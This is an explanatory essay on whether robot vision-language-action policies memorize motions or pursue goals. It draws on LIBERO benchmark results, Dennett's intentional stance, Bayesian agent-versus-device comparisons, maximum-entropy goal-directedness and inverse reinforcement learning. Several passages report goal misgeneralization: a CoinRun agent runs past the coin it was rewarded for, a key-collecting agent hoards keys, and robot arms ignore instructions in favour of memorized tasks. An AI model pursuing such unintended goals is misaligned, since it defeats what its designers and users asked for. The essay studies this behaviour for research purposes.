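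They also ran 50 trials of each task with the objects in new positions. The average success of OpenVLA and π0 fell to about zero on all four suites. When they increased the distance gradually in a separate test, both policies collapsed once the object had moved more than 0.2 units, while π0.5 kept some success up to 0.4 units. If the units are metres, as is usual in robot simulators, 0.2 is a large move on a tabletop. A gripper that repeats exactly the same motion should miss once the object has moved a few centimetres, so any success near 0.2 would count against strict replay.

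π0.5 also did better in the trials with new positions. On LIBERO-Goal it kept an average success rate of 0.38, which sounds like a policy that copes with moved objects about a third of the time. The individual tasks show something else:

| LIBERO-Goal tasks, objects in new positions | π0.5 success |
|---|---|
| Cream cheese into the bowl | 0.98 |
| Wine bottle onto the cabinet | 0.98 |
| Bowl into the top drawer | 0.94 |
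| Wine bottle onto the rack | 0.88 |
| Each of the other six tasks | 0.00 |

π0.5 handled four tasks almost perfectly and failed the other six completely. After the objects had moved, it could still put the bowl in the drawer, but it never put it on the plate, the stove or the cabinet. Zhou and colleagues credit π0.5's advantage to its architecture and broader training data, which doesn't explain why the advantage appears in only some tasks. Perhaps the new layouts were harder in the six failed tasks, or perhaps the objects in the other four landed near places that appeared in its other training recordings. Either way, neither "memorizes" nor "generalizes" describes π0.5 as a whole.

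A success rate of zero is also ambiguous, because it doesn't distinguish between kinds of failure. *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) reports 50 trials per task with familiar objects in new places. π0 kept a very high success rate, while OpenVLA-OFT and RDT-1B often failed, but about 80% of the time their grippers moved to roughly the right location. When the task was to put a sponge in a pot, the arm missed the sponge by less than a centimetre. An arm that reaches for the sponge in its new place and misses the grasp isn't replaying a motion, but it would score the same zero as one that reaches for the old place.

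The two sets of results don't contradict each other, because they involve different tasks, training data and, in OpenVLA's case, versions of the model. They do suggest that whether a policy replays depends on how it was trained. Even π0 isn't consistent. *VLAs are Confined yet Capable of Generalizing to Novel Instructions* (2025) reports that when researchers steered π0 by manipulating its internal activations, it went to where a wine bottle had stood in training, even though the bottle was now in another reachable place.

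### Nonsense and paraphrase

Zhou and colleagues ran a nonsense test on the task of putting the salad dressing in the basket. The arm carried out the task when the instruction was "xxx", just as it did when they reworded the instruction as "grab the salad dressing and set it in the basket". They conclude that the policy disregards the content of its instructions. Yet their introduction also lists an inability to follow "slightly rephrased task instructions" among the policies' failures. A policy that ignored language entirely would not fail this way, because rewording its instructions could not affect what it does.

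*LIBERO-PRO* reports average success rates between 0.82 and 0.98 with paraphrased instructions across its four suites, never more than 8 points below the rates with the original wording. Success fell to around zero when the task itself changed, for example when the instruction named a different object. We would expect both results if the policies ignore the instruction.

But other tests show that wording can matter a lot. Watts and Cui (2026) found in *Rephrase Before You Act* that π0.5 turned on a LIBERO stove in every trial when told to "switch on the stove" but in only 2% of trials when told to "switch on the hot plate". On ten tasks from its fine-tuning data, deliberately convoluted wording cut its success from 97% to 47%. On 18 LIBERO tasks outside that data, the same kind of wording made no measurable difference (52% with the standard instruction, 48% with the convoluted one). Watts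 and Cui searched for phrasings that cause trouble, so ordinary rewording would have a smaller effect than these numbers suggest. Still, a policy that ignored its instruction could not show a 98-point gap between two ways of asking for the same thing.

Policies also differ in how they respond to instructions without any content. Xie and Alanwar gave OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 gibberish or an empty string. *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) replaced every instruction to π0 with a generic command such as "do something". Success rates depended on both the policy and the suite:

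| Policy | LIBERO-Object | LIBERO-Spatial | LIBERO-Goal | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97–100% | 61–64% | 10–13% | Xie and Alanwar |
| π0.5 | 62–72% | 76–79% | 7–12% | Xie and Alanwar |
| π0 | 43.4% | 29.2% | 2.2% | *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* |

The salad dressing task belongs to LIBERO-Object, where the layout alone is enough to identify the task. OpenVLA-OFT does seem to ignore the instruction there. π0 doesn't, since its success rate falls by more than half when the command is empty.

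A policy can be sensitive to an instruction without following it. It may treat the sentence as part of what it recognizes, alongside the look of the table. An unfamiliar sentence then makes the whole situation unfamiliar, and performance drops, although the policy was never working out what the sentence asks for. Watts and Cui suggest something close to this when they write that success on fine-tuned tasks seems to rest on memorized phrasings. The matching can't be exact, however, because on LIBERO-Goal both of Xie and Alanwar's policies completed the instructed task in 96% to 97% of trials with a paraphrase, about the same as with the original sentence.

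On LIBERO-Goal, gibberish instructions also produced results like those of the cup experiment. The policies mostly carried out one default task, such as turning on the stove, whatever the scene had been set up to test. Like He and colleagues' policy when it was shown a cat, they fell back on something familiar. But repeating a task doesn't necessarily mean repeating the same motion, and these trials don't show whether the arm would have followed the stove to a new position.

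### Does the word explain anything?

Saying that a robot policy memorized a task explains its behavior only if we can use it to predict what the policy will do in untried cases. If the only evidence is that the arm did what it did in training, "it memorized the task" restates the observation. In their account of memorization, He and colleagues make three such predictions: motions will cluster on recorded ones instead of falling between them, a plain lookup table will work as well as the policy, and the effect will fade as data become denser. They confirmed the first two on a robot, and the third only in toy models.

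If policies memorize the link between scene and task, they should ignore their instructions whenever the image already identifies the task. Results on the LIBERO suites fit this prediction fairly well, but Xie and Alanwar tried to produce the effect and failed. They fine-tuned OpenVLA on LIBERO-Goal with a coloured square painted in the corner of every training image, using a different colour for each of the ten tasks. The policy could therefore have memorized the colours and ignored the instructions. When the square's colour didn't match the instruction, the policy still completed the instructed task in 92% of trials, compared with 93% for a policy trained without squares.

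Xie and Alanwar's explanation is that the pretrained model could already use language well enough to fit the data, so training put little pressure on it to use the square. In LIBERO-Object, the policy relies on the layout because the vision network represents it from the start. If that is right, explaining why a policy memorized a scene requires knowing which cues the pretrained model could already use, as well as how predictive the scene was. The result comes from one fairly short fine-tuning run, though, and longer training might have changed it.

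A robot policy can memorize its recordings and still have a goal. "Memorized" describes how a policy came by its behaviour and how closely it sticks to its recordings, while "goal" describes how the behaviour responds when circumstances change. A waiter who has learned that table six always orders tea will bring tea even on the day the customers there ask for coffee. He has memorized the order, but he is also trying to get tea to the table, since he will walk around a chair that blocks his way and go back for a clean cup if he drops one.

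A robot policy might combine different kinds of memory in a single run. It could use the look of the grocery table to select the task of fetching the dressing, reach the bottle with a skill that adapts to the bottle's position, and then replay a fixed motion that carries the bottle to where the basket always stood. This policy would seem to have a goal if we moved only the bottle, but not if we moved only the basket, so we would have to test each change separately to find out what it had learned.

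## Telling a goal from a fixed motion by behaviour

People usually say that a robot arm is trying to get a bottle, rather than only going through a motion, when that description better predicts what the arm does. Philosophers have worked out when it is reasonable to attribute goals this way, and computer scientists have turned the method into calculations. These calculations also show which trials can tell a goal from a motion.

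### The intentional stance

The best-known philosophical account is Daniel Dennett's *Intentional Systems* (1971), which describes three ways to predict a chess computer's moves. With the physical stance, we calculate its response from its physical state and the laws of nature, which would work in principle but take far too long. With the design stance, we follow the program's instructions and assume that every part works as intended. By 1971, the best chess programs were too complex even for their designers to predict this way. That leaves the intentional stance, in which we assume that the machine is rational, work out what information and goals it has, and predict that it will make the best move given both. We predict animals the same way. If a mouse can see a cat at one hole and cheese at another, we expect it to go for the cheese, without knowing anything about its brain or training.

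Dennett adds that a thing is an intentional system only in relation to someone who is trying to predict it, which seems to let anything have goals. In *True Believers* (1981), he considers this problem by imagining that the lectern in his lecture room is a rational being that believes it stands at the centre of the civilized world and wants to stay there. This description correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put, but we already knew that and chose its beliefs and desires to match. "Do what the operator demonstrated here" is an empty goal for the same reason, since we choose it to match a motion we already know.

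A goal describes behaviour better than a fixed motion does when many different movements lead to the same outcome. Dennett imagines Martians who can predict people from physics alone, down to the finger movements of a stockbroker phoning in an order for shares. He argues that they would still miss something real if they didn't see that countless other finger movements would have had the same effect on the market. *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior* (Samengo, 2017) similarly describes goal-directed agents as flexible systems that reach the goal from many starting points and can usually get around obstacles. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* adds that it is worth saying an animal wants food if it seeks food in many ways, in response to different sensory inputs, and no single mechanism covers exactly those cases.

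By that standard, a goal adds nothing to the description of an arm that makes one motion at one table, because "runs the recorded motion" already covers every case. If the same arm reaches for the bottle in a dozen places, from a dozen starting poses, "goes for the bottle" is a shorter description than a list of its motions.

### Agents, devices and Bayes' rule

Langosco and colleagues took the comparison in their definition from Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, who turned Dennett's idea into a calculation. It uses the same two sums, p_agt(τ) over possible goals and p_dev(τ) over possible rules, for the probability of a run τ. In the general theory, a description that takes ℓ bits to write down gets a prior weight of 2^−ℓ, so simple rules and simple goals count for more. If agents and devices are equally likely at the start, Bayes' rule gives

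P(agent | τ) = p_agt(τ) / (p_agt(τ) + p_dev(τ))

Real agents make mistakes, so Orseau and colleagues assume that an agent takes one of the best actions with probability 1 − ε and a worse one otherwise. They then average over all values of ε, so nobody has to know in advance how competent the agent is.

They illustrate the comparison with examples from Dennett. We could say that a falling stone wants to reach the ground, but that would leave its parabolic path unexplained, while Newton's laws give the path directly. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if it's too cold, start heating" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. The policy network of the Go program AlphaGo is purely reactive, but describing it mechanically would take a huge list of weights, while "it wants to win at Go" takes a few words. For the arm at the grocery table, the alternative to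 a goal is a description like "move to this spot and close the gripper", which is as short as any goal, so the VLA's billions of weights are not a reason to call it an agent.

Orseau and colleagues tried the method on a triangle that an experimenter moved around a small grid containing four coloured balloons, which were the possible goals. A device could react only to the kind of cell in front of it and its own last move, giving 24 situations and about 10¹⁴ different rules. The table gives the negative natural logarithm of each probability, so lower numbers mean a better explanation, and a difference of 1 changes the odds by a factor of about 2.7.

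| What the triangle did | Device | Agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Went straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Reached a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device, narrowly |

The rule "turn right at a wall" explains the triangle's path along the walls far better than a goal of avoiding them does. The triangle's slow trip to the balloon does suggest a goal, because few simple rules would have taken it there at all. A robot's behaviour can also be evidence of a goal, even if it is clumsy.

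### The walker that returned to the old goal

Langosco and colleagues applied the method to a grid of 20 by 20 squares, treating every accessible square as a possible goal. In training, the goal always stood in the same place. They then compared ways in which a policy might behave after something changed:

- One policy walked by the shortest route to where the goal used to be, ignoring its new position. It scored 0.9999 as an agent.
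- Another had memorized the path from the usual start to the usual goal, and started somewhere else. It scored 0.0674.
- A policy that found the goal wherever it was also scored 0.9999.

So the method separated a wrong goal from a memorized path, as they intended. But they scripted these runs without a trained network, and the script for the memorized path was unusual. From its new starting square, the walker took up to 50 random steps and followed the memorized path only if it happened to cross it. Neither description explains such a run well (72 for agents and 69 for devices, on the scale used above). The low score therefore has a lot to do with random wandering, and it doesn't show how a robot that smoothly replays a motion would score.

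If the memorized-path walker had started on its usual square, it would have taken the shortest route to the goal. Runs like that scored 0.9999 in the same experiment. The method can detect memorization only when something has changed since training.

Langosco and colleagues also counted "go to this square" as a goal. By analogy, an arm that returned to the dressing's old spot from any starting pose, steering around obstacles, would count as having a place as its goal, much as the CoinRun agent seemed to aim for the end of the level. To distinguish this from a replayed motion, we would need to change the arm's starting position as well as the bottle's. Many VLAs output small changes in the gripper's position. If such a policy replayed the same changes from a start 5 cm further left, it would finish 5 cm to the left of the old spot, whereas an arm aiming for the spot would correct the difference.

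### Sixteen cells

A small example shows how much evidence each kind of trial provides. Divide the grocery table into 16 cells. In every training demonstration, the salad dressing stood in cell 6. Now we ask for the soup, which stands in some other cell, and note the cell where the gripper closes. An arm that goes to the right cell and fumbles the grasp still counts as having gone there. Suppose that three hypotheses are equally likely at the start:

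- **Fixed endpoint.** The arm always heads for the same cell, which could be any of the 16.
- **Free table.** The arm has a separate stored endpoint for each layout of the objects. Each entry could be any of the 16 cells, and one entry tells us nothing about another.
- **Object goal.** The arm heads for one object wherever it stands, either the dressing or the soup.

Under each hypothesis, the arm reaches the cell it is heading for with probability 0.9. The remaining 0.1 is spread evenly over the other 15 cells, so each has probability 1/150. The hypotheses start out equally likely, so we can compare them by how probable each makes the results.

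**Four trials with the dressing in cell 6.** The gripper closes at cell 6 every time.

- Fixed endpoint: 1/16 × 0.9⁴ = 0.041
- Free table: 1/16 × 0.9⁴ = 0.041, since all four trials use the same entry
- Object goal: 1/2 × 0.9⁴ = 0.328

Each sum also has terms for the wrong cells or the wrong object, but they add up to around a billionth. The odds favour the object goal by 8 to 1, although the arm has done nothing that a fixed motion wouldn't do. This advantage comes entirely from the priors, which are spread over two options for the object goal and 16 for each of the others. With 16 objects on the table, the odds would be even.

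In four trials, we put the dressing bottle in new cells (2, 9, 11 and 16), and the gripper closes on it each time.

A fixed endpoint can match one of these trials at most. Four of the 16 possible endpoints match one trial each, and the other twelve match none:

4/16 × 0.9 × (1/150)³ + 12/16 × (1/150)⁴ = 6.8 × 10⁻⁸

Under the free table, each new layout has its own unknown entry. The probability that the gripper closes on any particular cell is 1/16 × 0.9 + 15/16 × 1/150, which is exactly 1/16. For four trials:

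(1/16)⁴ = 1.5 × 10⁻⁵

The object goal still gives 1/2 × 0.9⁴ = 0.328. It now beats the fixed endpoint by about 4.8 million to 1 and the free table by about 21,500 to 1.

**Four returns to cell 6.** The dressing stands in the same four new cells, but the gripper closes at cell 6 every time. The fixed endpoint gives 0.041 again, and the free table again gives 1.5 × 10⁻⁵, since it treats every pattern of endpoints alike. The object goal can explain the results only as four errors in a row:

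(1/150)⁴ = 2.0 × 10⁻⁹

| Result of four trials | Fixed endpoint | Free table | Object goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dressing in cell 6, gripper closes there | 0.041 | 0.041 | 0.328 |
| Dressing in new cells, gripper follows it | 6.8 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.328 |
| Dressing in new cells, gripper returns to cell 6 | 0.041 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁹ |

The fixed endpoint is now favoured by about 21 million to 1 over the object goal and about 2,700 to 1 over the free table. The policies whose paths hardly changed when Zhou and colleagues moved the target object belong in this last row.

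Mixed results are much less informative. If the gripper followed the dressing twice and returned to cell 6 twice, the results would favour the object goal over the free table by only about 1.2 to 1. This split would be a reason to suspect that all three hypotheses are wrong. For example, the arm might follow the bottle near its old position but repeat the recorded motion when the bottle is far away.

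### Maximum-entropy goal-directedness

The agent-or-device comparison gives the probability that a system is an agent, and it needs a list of devices to compare with. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure instead how much a goal helps to predict behaviour, compared with guessing at random. They call the measure maximum-entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. For a single decision, it starts from a model of how something with a goal would act:

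π_β(action | situation) ∝ exp(β × expected utility of the action)

The utility function expresses the goal, and β says how reliably the system pursues it. At β = 0 the choice is random, and at very large β it is always the best one. For a given level of success, this model assumes nothing else about the behaviour, which is what "maximum entropy" refers to. MEG is then the average advantage over a random guess, using the value of β that fits best:

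MEG = max over β of the average of [log π_β(action | situation) − log(1 / number of actions)]

In their example, a mouse has cheese on its left or its right and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best-fitting model also goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. That model's average log probability is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin flip, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions.

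MEG doesn't assume that a system with a goal pursues it well, and multiplying the utilities by a constant leaves the score unchanged. The score is zero for any outcome the system can't affect. It also depends on how hard the goal is to reach. In a small gridworld, the score fell when MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target region, because more policies would have done well without aiming for it. Similarly, getting a bottle into a basket that covered half the table would be weak evidence of a goal.

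However, a fixed motion can also beat random guessing. Suppose the gripper chooses among 16 cells and the candidate goal is to close on the dressing. As long as the dressing stays in cell 6, an arm that follows it and an arm that always returns to cell 6 both score 2.18, out of a maximum of 2.77. If we put the dressing in a new cell each trial, the arm that follows it still scores 2.18, while the arm that returns to cell 6 drops to 0.04. (The score isn't quite zero because this arm hits the dressing less often than chance would, and MEG also counts reliably avoiding an outcome as being directed at it.) MacDermott and colleagues list this sensitivity to circumstances as a limitation and suggest that deliberately changing the environment might separate true goals from ones that happen to predict well in one setting.

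The score also depends on which outcomes we measure. Any policy that always acts the same way in the same situation is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions, so a replayed motion would get a perfect score if we measured only the arm's movements. We therefore need to measure where the objects end up. For a robot that takes instructions, MacDermott and colleagues recommend measuring the instruction too. Otherwise a perfectly obedient arm, told to fetch the soup half the time and the dressing half the time, would seem to have no consistent preference.

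In practice, computing MEG requires running other policies in the same environment, so recordings alone aren't enough. This is possible in a simulator like LIBERO. However, MacDermott and colleagues warn that the calculation may be intractable for complex environments, and they have tried it only on a small scale.

### The lookup-table objection

A large enough table can mimic any finite behaviour. One possible free table has the entries 2, 9, 11 and 16 for the four new layouts, and it predicts those trials as well as the object goal does. Fit to those trials alone is therefore no reason to prefer the goal.

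One reply is that the matching table is one of 16⁴ = 65,536 possible tables, and nobody could have said beforehand which one. We could predict all four cells from the goal as soon as we put the bottle down. Each further layout in which the arm follows the bottle multiplies the odds against the free table by 14.4. We could pick the right table after watching the trials, but we would then be fitting our description to what we already knew, as in Dennett's lectern example.

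In practice, the lookup table would have to be enormous. In *True Believers*, Dennett points out that adding even 10% more inputs tends to make a system more complex by orders of magnitude. There are about 29 billion ways to place ten different objects on 16 cells, with at most one object per cell, and LIBERO has 50 demonstrations per task. A policy that handled new layouts reliably could not be doing so by storing an answer for each.

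But a policy can make predictions for layouts it has never seen without having a goal. A lookup policy such as the one He and colleagues built does this, unlike the free table. If its recordings came only from cell 6, the four moves would show that it has no goal, but if they came from many cells, we would need to test positions well away from all of them.

Orseau and colleagues discuss a deeper version of the problem, which arises if devices include every possible program. Some devices then contain a planner and a goal of their own, so describing an agent as a device takes at most a fixed number of extra bits. As a result, the odds in favour of an agent can't grow beyond a certain limit, however long we watch. They propose a prior that also penalizes programs for long running times, which greatly weakens the effect. The problem didn't arise in their gridworld because devices could react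 only to the cell ahead and the last move.

The same thing would happen at the grocery table if we added the rule "steer the gripper towards the dressing and close it" to the list of devices. That rule predicts all four moves as well as the object goal does. We could tell them apart by putting a box between the gripper and the bottle. An arm with only the steering rule would push against the box, while an arm that was trying to get the bottle and could plan a detour would go around it. An arm that couldn't plan a detour would get stuck even if it was trying to get the bottle, so getting stuck doesn't show that an arm has no goal.

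### Dependence on the priors

Bayesian results depend on the priors, and in the trials with the dressing in cell 6 the priors alone decided the result. A sceptic might start with odds of 1,000 to 1 against the object goal, because the policy learned by copying a few hundred nearly identical demonstrations. After the four training-like trials, the odds are still 125 to 1 against it. After the four trials in new cells, the odds are about 21 to 1 in its favour over the free table and 4,800 to 1 over the fixed endpoint. Even if the arm missed its intended cell half the time, the four trials in new cells would still favour the object goal over the free table by about 2,000 to 1, starting from equal odds.

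More trials can overcome a sceptical prior, but they can't make up for a missing hypothesis. In another of Orseau and colleagues' runs, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. When they considered agents that can change goals, the agent description scored 30.3 on the scale used earlier, far better than the device description's 64.5. When they considered only agents with a fixed goal, the agent description scored 92.1, worse than the device description. So whether the same movements count as goal-directed or mechanical depends on what kinds of agent we consider.

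Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, sample policies instead of writing the priors down directly. They generate one set at random and another by solving for randomly chosen rewards, then train a classifier to tell the two sets apart. They measure a policy's goal-directedness by the odds the classifier gives that it came from the second set. In their toy environments, with ten states and four actions, the most useful clue was whether the policy tended to stay in one state. The choice of rewards to sample is still a prior, but researchers can inspect and change it. For robots, researchers might train some policies to follow an object and others to replay a motion, and see which group an unknown policy resembles.

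### Is the goal in the eye of the observer?

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that no one can measure goal-directedness objectively. On their view, a score like MEG measures only how well a formal model fits a system, and that model depends on choices someone made.

Some of their examples involve outcomes that the system can't influence. In a maze without cheese, every route is equally good for getting cheese, so wandering about looks the same as pursuing it. MacDermott and colleagues proved that MEG is zero in such cases. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is then also the highest possible score, so every behaviour is equally goal-directed towards the cheese. If the cheese is replaced with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it turns, they think the answer depends on how we set up the model. The equivalent at the grocery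 table is to take the dressing away. If the arm still closes its gripper at cell 6, that is some evidence of a fixed motion, but the arm can't succeed at fetching a dressing that isn't there, so moving the bottle is the better test.

Their objection about granularity is harder to answer. If a mouse goes to the cheese, does it want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger? We can always add another detail to the description of a goal, and they see no general way to decide which details belong. They also show that the calculations become intractable when two agents each try to anticipate the other. This matters less for an arm alone at a table than for a robot working alongside people.

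Dennett anticipated part of this. He writes that we are free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but that the facts about whether it succeeds are "perfectly objective". He also accepts that two interpretations of the same person may work equally well, and that this too can be a matter of fact. Orseau and colleagues likewise call their probability subjective because it depends on the observer's prior knowledge.

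So the claim that the arm "has the goal of fetching the dressing" depends partly on which hypotheses we chose to compare. Whether the gripper followed the bottle to cells 2, 9, 11 and 16 doesn't depend on that choice. Anyone who uses the same hypotheses and priors will get the same odds from those trials. So will someone who says the arm goes for "the tallest thing on the table", as long as the dressing is always the tallest thing there.

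## When several goals fit the same behaviour

An arm that follows the salad dressing to every new spot on the table probably has a goal, but we still wouldn't know which one. Testing it in the right scenes would remove some of this uncertainty, but no number of scenes would remove all of it.

### Inferring rewards from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning takes an agent's behaviour and tries to work out which reward the agent is maximizing. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from an earlier theorem by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who introduced the problem. A policy π is optimal exactly when, for every action a that the agent could have taken instead,

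(P_π − P_a) V ≥ 0, where V = (I − γP_π)⁻¹ R

R lists the reward for arriving in each state, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. P_π holds the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under the policy, P_a holds the same probabilities for action a, and I is the identity matrix. V is the total reward the agent can expect from each state onwards, so the condition means that no other action leads to better states on average. Infinitely many choices of R may satisfy it for the same behaviour.

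Amin and Singh separate two reasons for this. One is representational unidentifiability, which arises because different numbers can express the same preferences. If we add the same amount to every state's reward, or multiply all the rewards by a positive number, the agent will do the same thing in every environment. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 describe the same goal as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Amin and Singh consider this kind superficial, like the choice between dollars and cents.

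Amin and Singh also count a constant reward as a representational case. If every state has the same reward, the left-hand side of the condition is zero whatever the agent does. Any behaviour is then optimal, so no number of experiments can rule out that the agent doesn't care about anything. They let their method give any answer for such an agent, which is reasonable when we already know that the agent wants something. But the method could also return a goal for an arm that repeats a fixed motion, so we need a separate test of whether the arm has a goal at all, such as the comparison between agents and devices.

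Experimental unidentifiability is the more useful idea for robots. It arises when two goals differ but the agent hasn't yet faced a situation in which they call for different behaviour. In Amin and Singh's example, an agent in a small maze always takes the shortest path to a square x. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or perhaps another square, y, is worth a little too, and the agent passes through y whenever it lies on a shortest path. We can find out by moving the walls. In one new maze, the agent's route shows that y is rewarding. In another, the agent goes to y instead of x when x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4. If rewards lose 20% of their value per step, y must be worth at least 0.8⁷, or about 21%, as much as x.

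An experimenter who could rearrange the agent's world at will would need few environments to identify its goal, because the number grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. Amin and Singh's method first has the agent choose between pairs of states to find the best and the worst. It then has the agent choose between each remaining state and a gamble on those two, adjusting the odds until the agent is indifferent. Results from a single environment are poor. In simulations with one square worth 10 and five worth 1, their best estimate from one maze was off by more than 5 on at least one square.

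These results assume that the agent acts optimally, but a fumbling robot arm does not. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) prove that if an agent's choices are partly random, watching it in sufficiently different environments recovers its reward up to an added constant. Some randomness helps, because how often an agent picks the worse option shows how much less it values that option.

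Langosco and colleagues connect this to goal misgeneralization, which can arise when two goals call for different behaviour only in situations the agent first meets after training. At the grocery table, neither the demonstrations nor the trials with the bottle in its usual place include such a situation.

### Narrowing the goal in simpler agents

Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun agent ran to the end of the level and ignored the coin. Its goal might have been to move right, or to reach the wall that always stood next to the coin in training. To test this, the researchers built levels with an end wall that the agent could walk through. The agent reached the wall 114 times and passed through it every time, so its behaviour fits "move right" and not "go to the wall".

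The agent also has a second network, the critic, which estimates how much reward will follow from each situation and helps train the network that chooses actions. The critic's estimates peaked just before the agent passed through the wall, about where the coin lay in training. They were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. The agent's actions and the critic's estimates therefore suggest different goals. Behavioural cloning doesn't use a critic, so a cloned robot policy lacks this second source of evidence about its goal.

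The permeable wall ruled out one rival explanation but left others. An agent that tries to get as far right as possible would pass through it, and so would one that just presses "right" and dodges obstacles. A level where the agent must first go left to get further right could distinguish the two.

In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random in a maze. They then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, not counting those where the red line blocked the way to the gem. It had therefore mostly learned to seek the colour rather than the shape, although the training reward fitted both equally well. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization only if the designers wanted the agent to collect lines.

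"Yellow" may not be the right description either. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) repeated the test with other colours and backgrounds. Agents trained on a red line chose it over a blue or green one more than 80% of the time. The paper suggests that avoidance of the other line may have played some part, and a choice between two objects can't show whether an agent seeks one or avoids the other. The study also compared red, yellow and white lines with a white gem, because these colours share one, two and three colour channels with white on a screen. An agent might be aiming for something like "a lot of red and green light", which people would be unlikely to include in a list of candidate goals.

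Agents can also learn to pursue a step towards the goal as if it were the goal. Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for opening chests, each of which needed a key, and trained it where keys were scarce. When keys were plentiful, it collected all of them before opening the last chests, and it sometimes chased the pictures of keys in its inventory display. At the grocery table, we could check for this by starting with the dressing already in the basket. If the arm takes the bottle out again, it is probably either pursuing the bottle itself or replaying part of a motion.

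### The frog and the fly

Philosophers have long argued over a similar case. A frog shoots out its tongue at anything small, dark and moving, and in its pond nearly everything like that is a fly. Is the frog after flies, or after small dark moving things? The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* reviews the debate, which is strictly about what the frog's visual state represents.

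Jerry Fodor argued that evolution can't settle whether a frog is snapping at flies or at small dark moving things. Where the two always coincide, snapping at one is as useful as snapping at the other. The usual reply is that evolution selects a trait for the effects that helped animals survive. Hearts both pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping kept animals alive. This doesn't settle the frog's case, because both properties helped the frog survive. Flies were its food, and it caught them by detecting small dark moving things.

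Philosophers have given several answers:

- Ruth Millikan says the state represents frog food, because snapping helped the frog's ancestors only when food was there. Critics reply that it also helped only when the fly carried no infection and no crow was standing nearby, and nobody wants to include those.
- Karen Neander says it represents something small, dark and moving, because the frog's eyes can't respond to nutritional value.
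- Nicholas Agar combines the two, as small, dark, moving food.
- Dennett and David Papineau think there may be no determinate answer for such a simple animal, and that this isn't a problem.

*Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* argues against accepting indeterminacy here, because we'd probably then have to accept it for many unconscious processes in people, which conflicts with cognitive science.

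Experiments on real frogs would not settle this disagreement, because everyone expects the frog to snap at a small dark pellet and the dispute is over whether the snap is a mistake. Millikan looks for the answer in the frog's history, while someone who wants to predict the frog's next snap looks at its dispositions. The two approaches can give different answers for trained agents too. In CoinRun, only the coin ever earned reward, so on a purely historical account the agent's goal would probably be the coin, even as the agent runs past it. Langosco and colleagues' behavioural goal is the one that predicts what the agent does, and I think it is the right one to use when asking whether a robot will obey.

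The arm raises the same problem as the frog and its pellet. If we fill the dressing bottle with water and close it again, an arm with only a camera will treat it exactly as before. We could say the arm wants dressing and has been fooled, or that it wants things that look like this bottle. Dennett and Papineau's answer seems fine here, because the arm ignores a request for soup either way. The differences between possible goals matter when we can reveal them by changing the scene.

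### Rival descriptions at the grocery table

Suppose the arm still fetches the dressing when we ask for the soup. At least four descriptions fit:

1. Fetch the dressing.
2. Fetch whatever stands in that place.
3. Do the task that this scene was collected for.
4. Copy the demonstrator, meaning repeat the movements that went with this scene.

Two changes are enough to tell these goals apart. We ask for the soup each time, and there is soup on both tables we use. First, we swap the bottle with a pack of butter elsewhere on the table. Second, we move the bottle to another table, where the operators always fetched the juice. We put the bottle in a new position there, and put a cereal box in the position the bottle had on the first table.

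| Description | Bottle and butter swapped | Bottle added to the juice table |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch the dressing | Bottle | Bottle |
| Fetch whatever stands in that place | Butter | Cereal |
| Do the task for this scene | Bottle | Juice |
| Copy the demonstrator's movements | Butter | Juice |
| Obey the instruction | Soup | Soup |

Each description gives a different pair of results, so if a policy followed one of them consistently, we could tell which. "Do the task for this scene" is the hardest to isolate, because within one scene it amounts to fetching the dressing. To isolate it, we have to change whatever the policy might use to recognize the scene, which could be the other groceries. Xie and Alanwar note that each LIBERO-Object task has its own set of distracting objects around the target, so these alone could identify the task.

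After Zhou and colleagues removed the dressing, the gripper closed on air. This is also some evidence against the goal "fetch whatever stands in that place", since nothing stood there.

### Is "copy the demonstrator" a goal?

On the training scenes, "copy the demonstrator" only restates the training objective. To apply it to new scenes, we have to decide what copying means there, and it can mean at least two things.

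It can mean repeating the recorded movements. This reading, which the table uses, gives clear predictions, but it describes trajectory replay or action lookup, not a goal.

Copying the demonstrators can also mean doing what they would have done in the new situation. They were following instructions, so they would have fetched the soup if someone had asked for it. On this reading, an arm that is asked for the soup and brings the dressing is failing to copy them.

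Imitation can be a real goal when there is someone to imitate, as with Shah and colleagues' agent, which followed its partner even along a wrong route. A VLA that learned from remote-controlled demonstrations has no demonstrator in its camera view, so we can't change the demonstrator's route and see whether the policy follows. We could only look for habits that served the operators' purpose but no longer do. For example, if a milk carton always forced the operators to make a detour, we could remove it. An arm that then went straight to the bottle would not be repeating recorded movements. If the arm still made the detour, we would learn less, because reaching the bottle could be its goal even if it had learned only one route.

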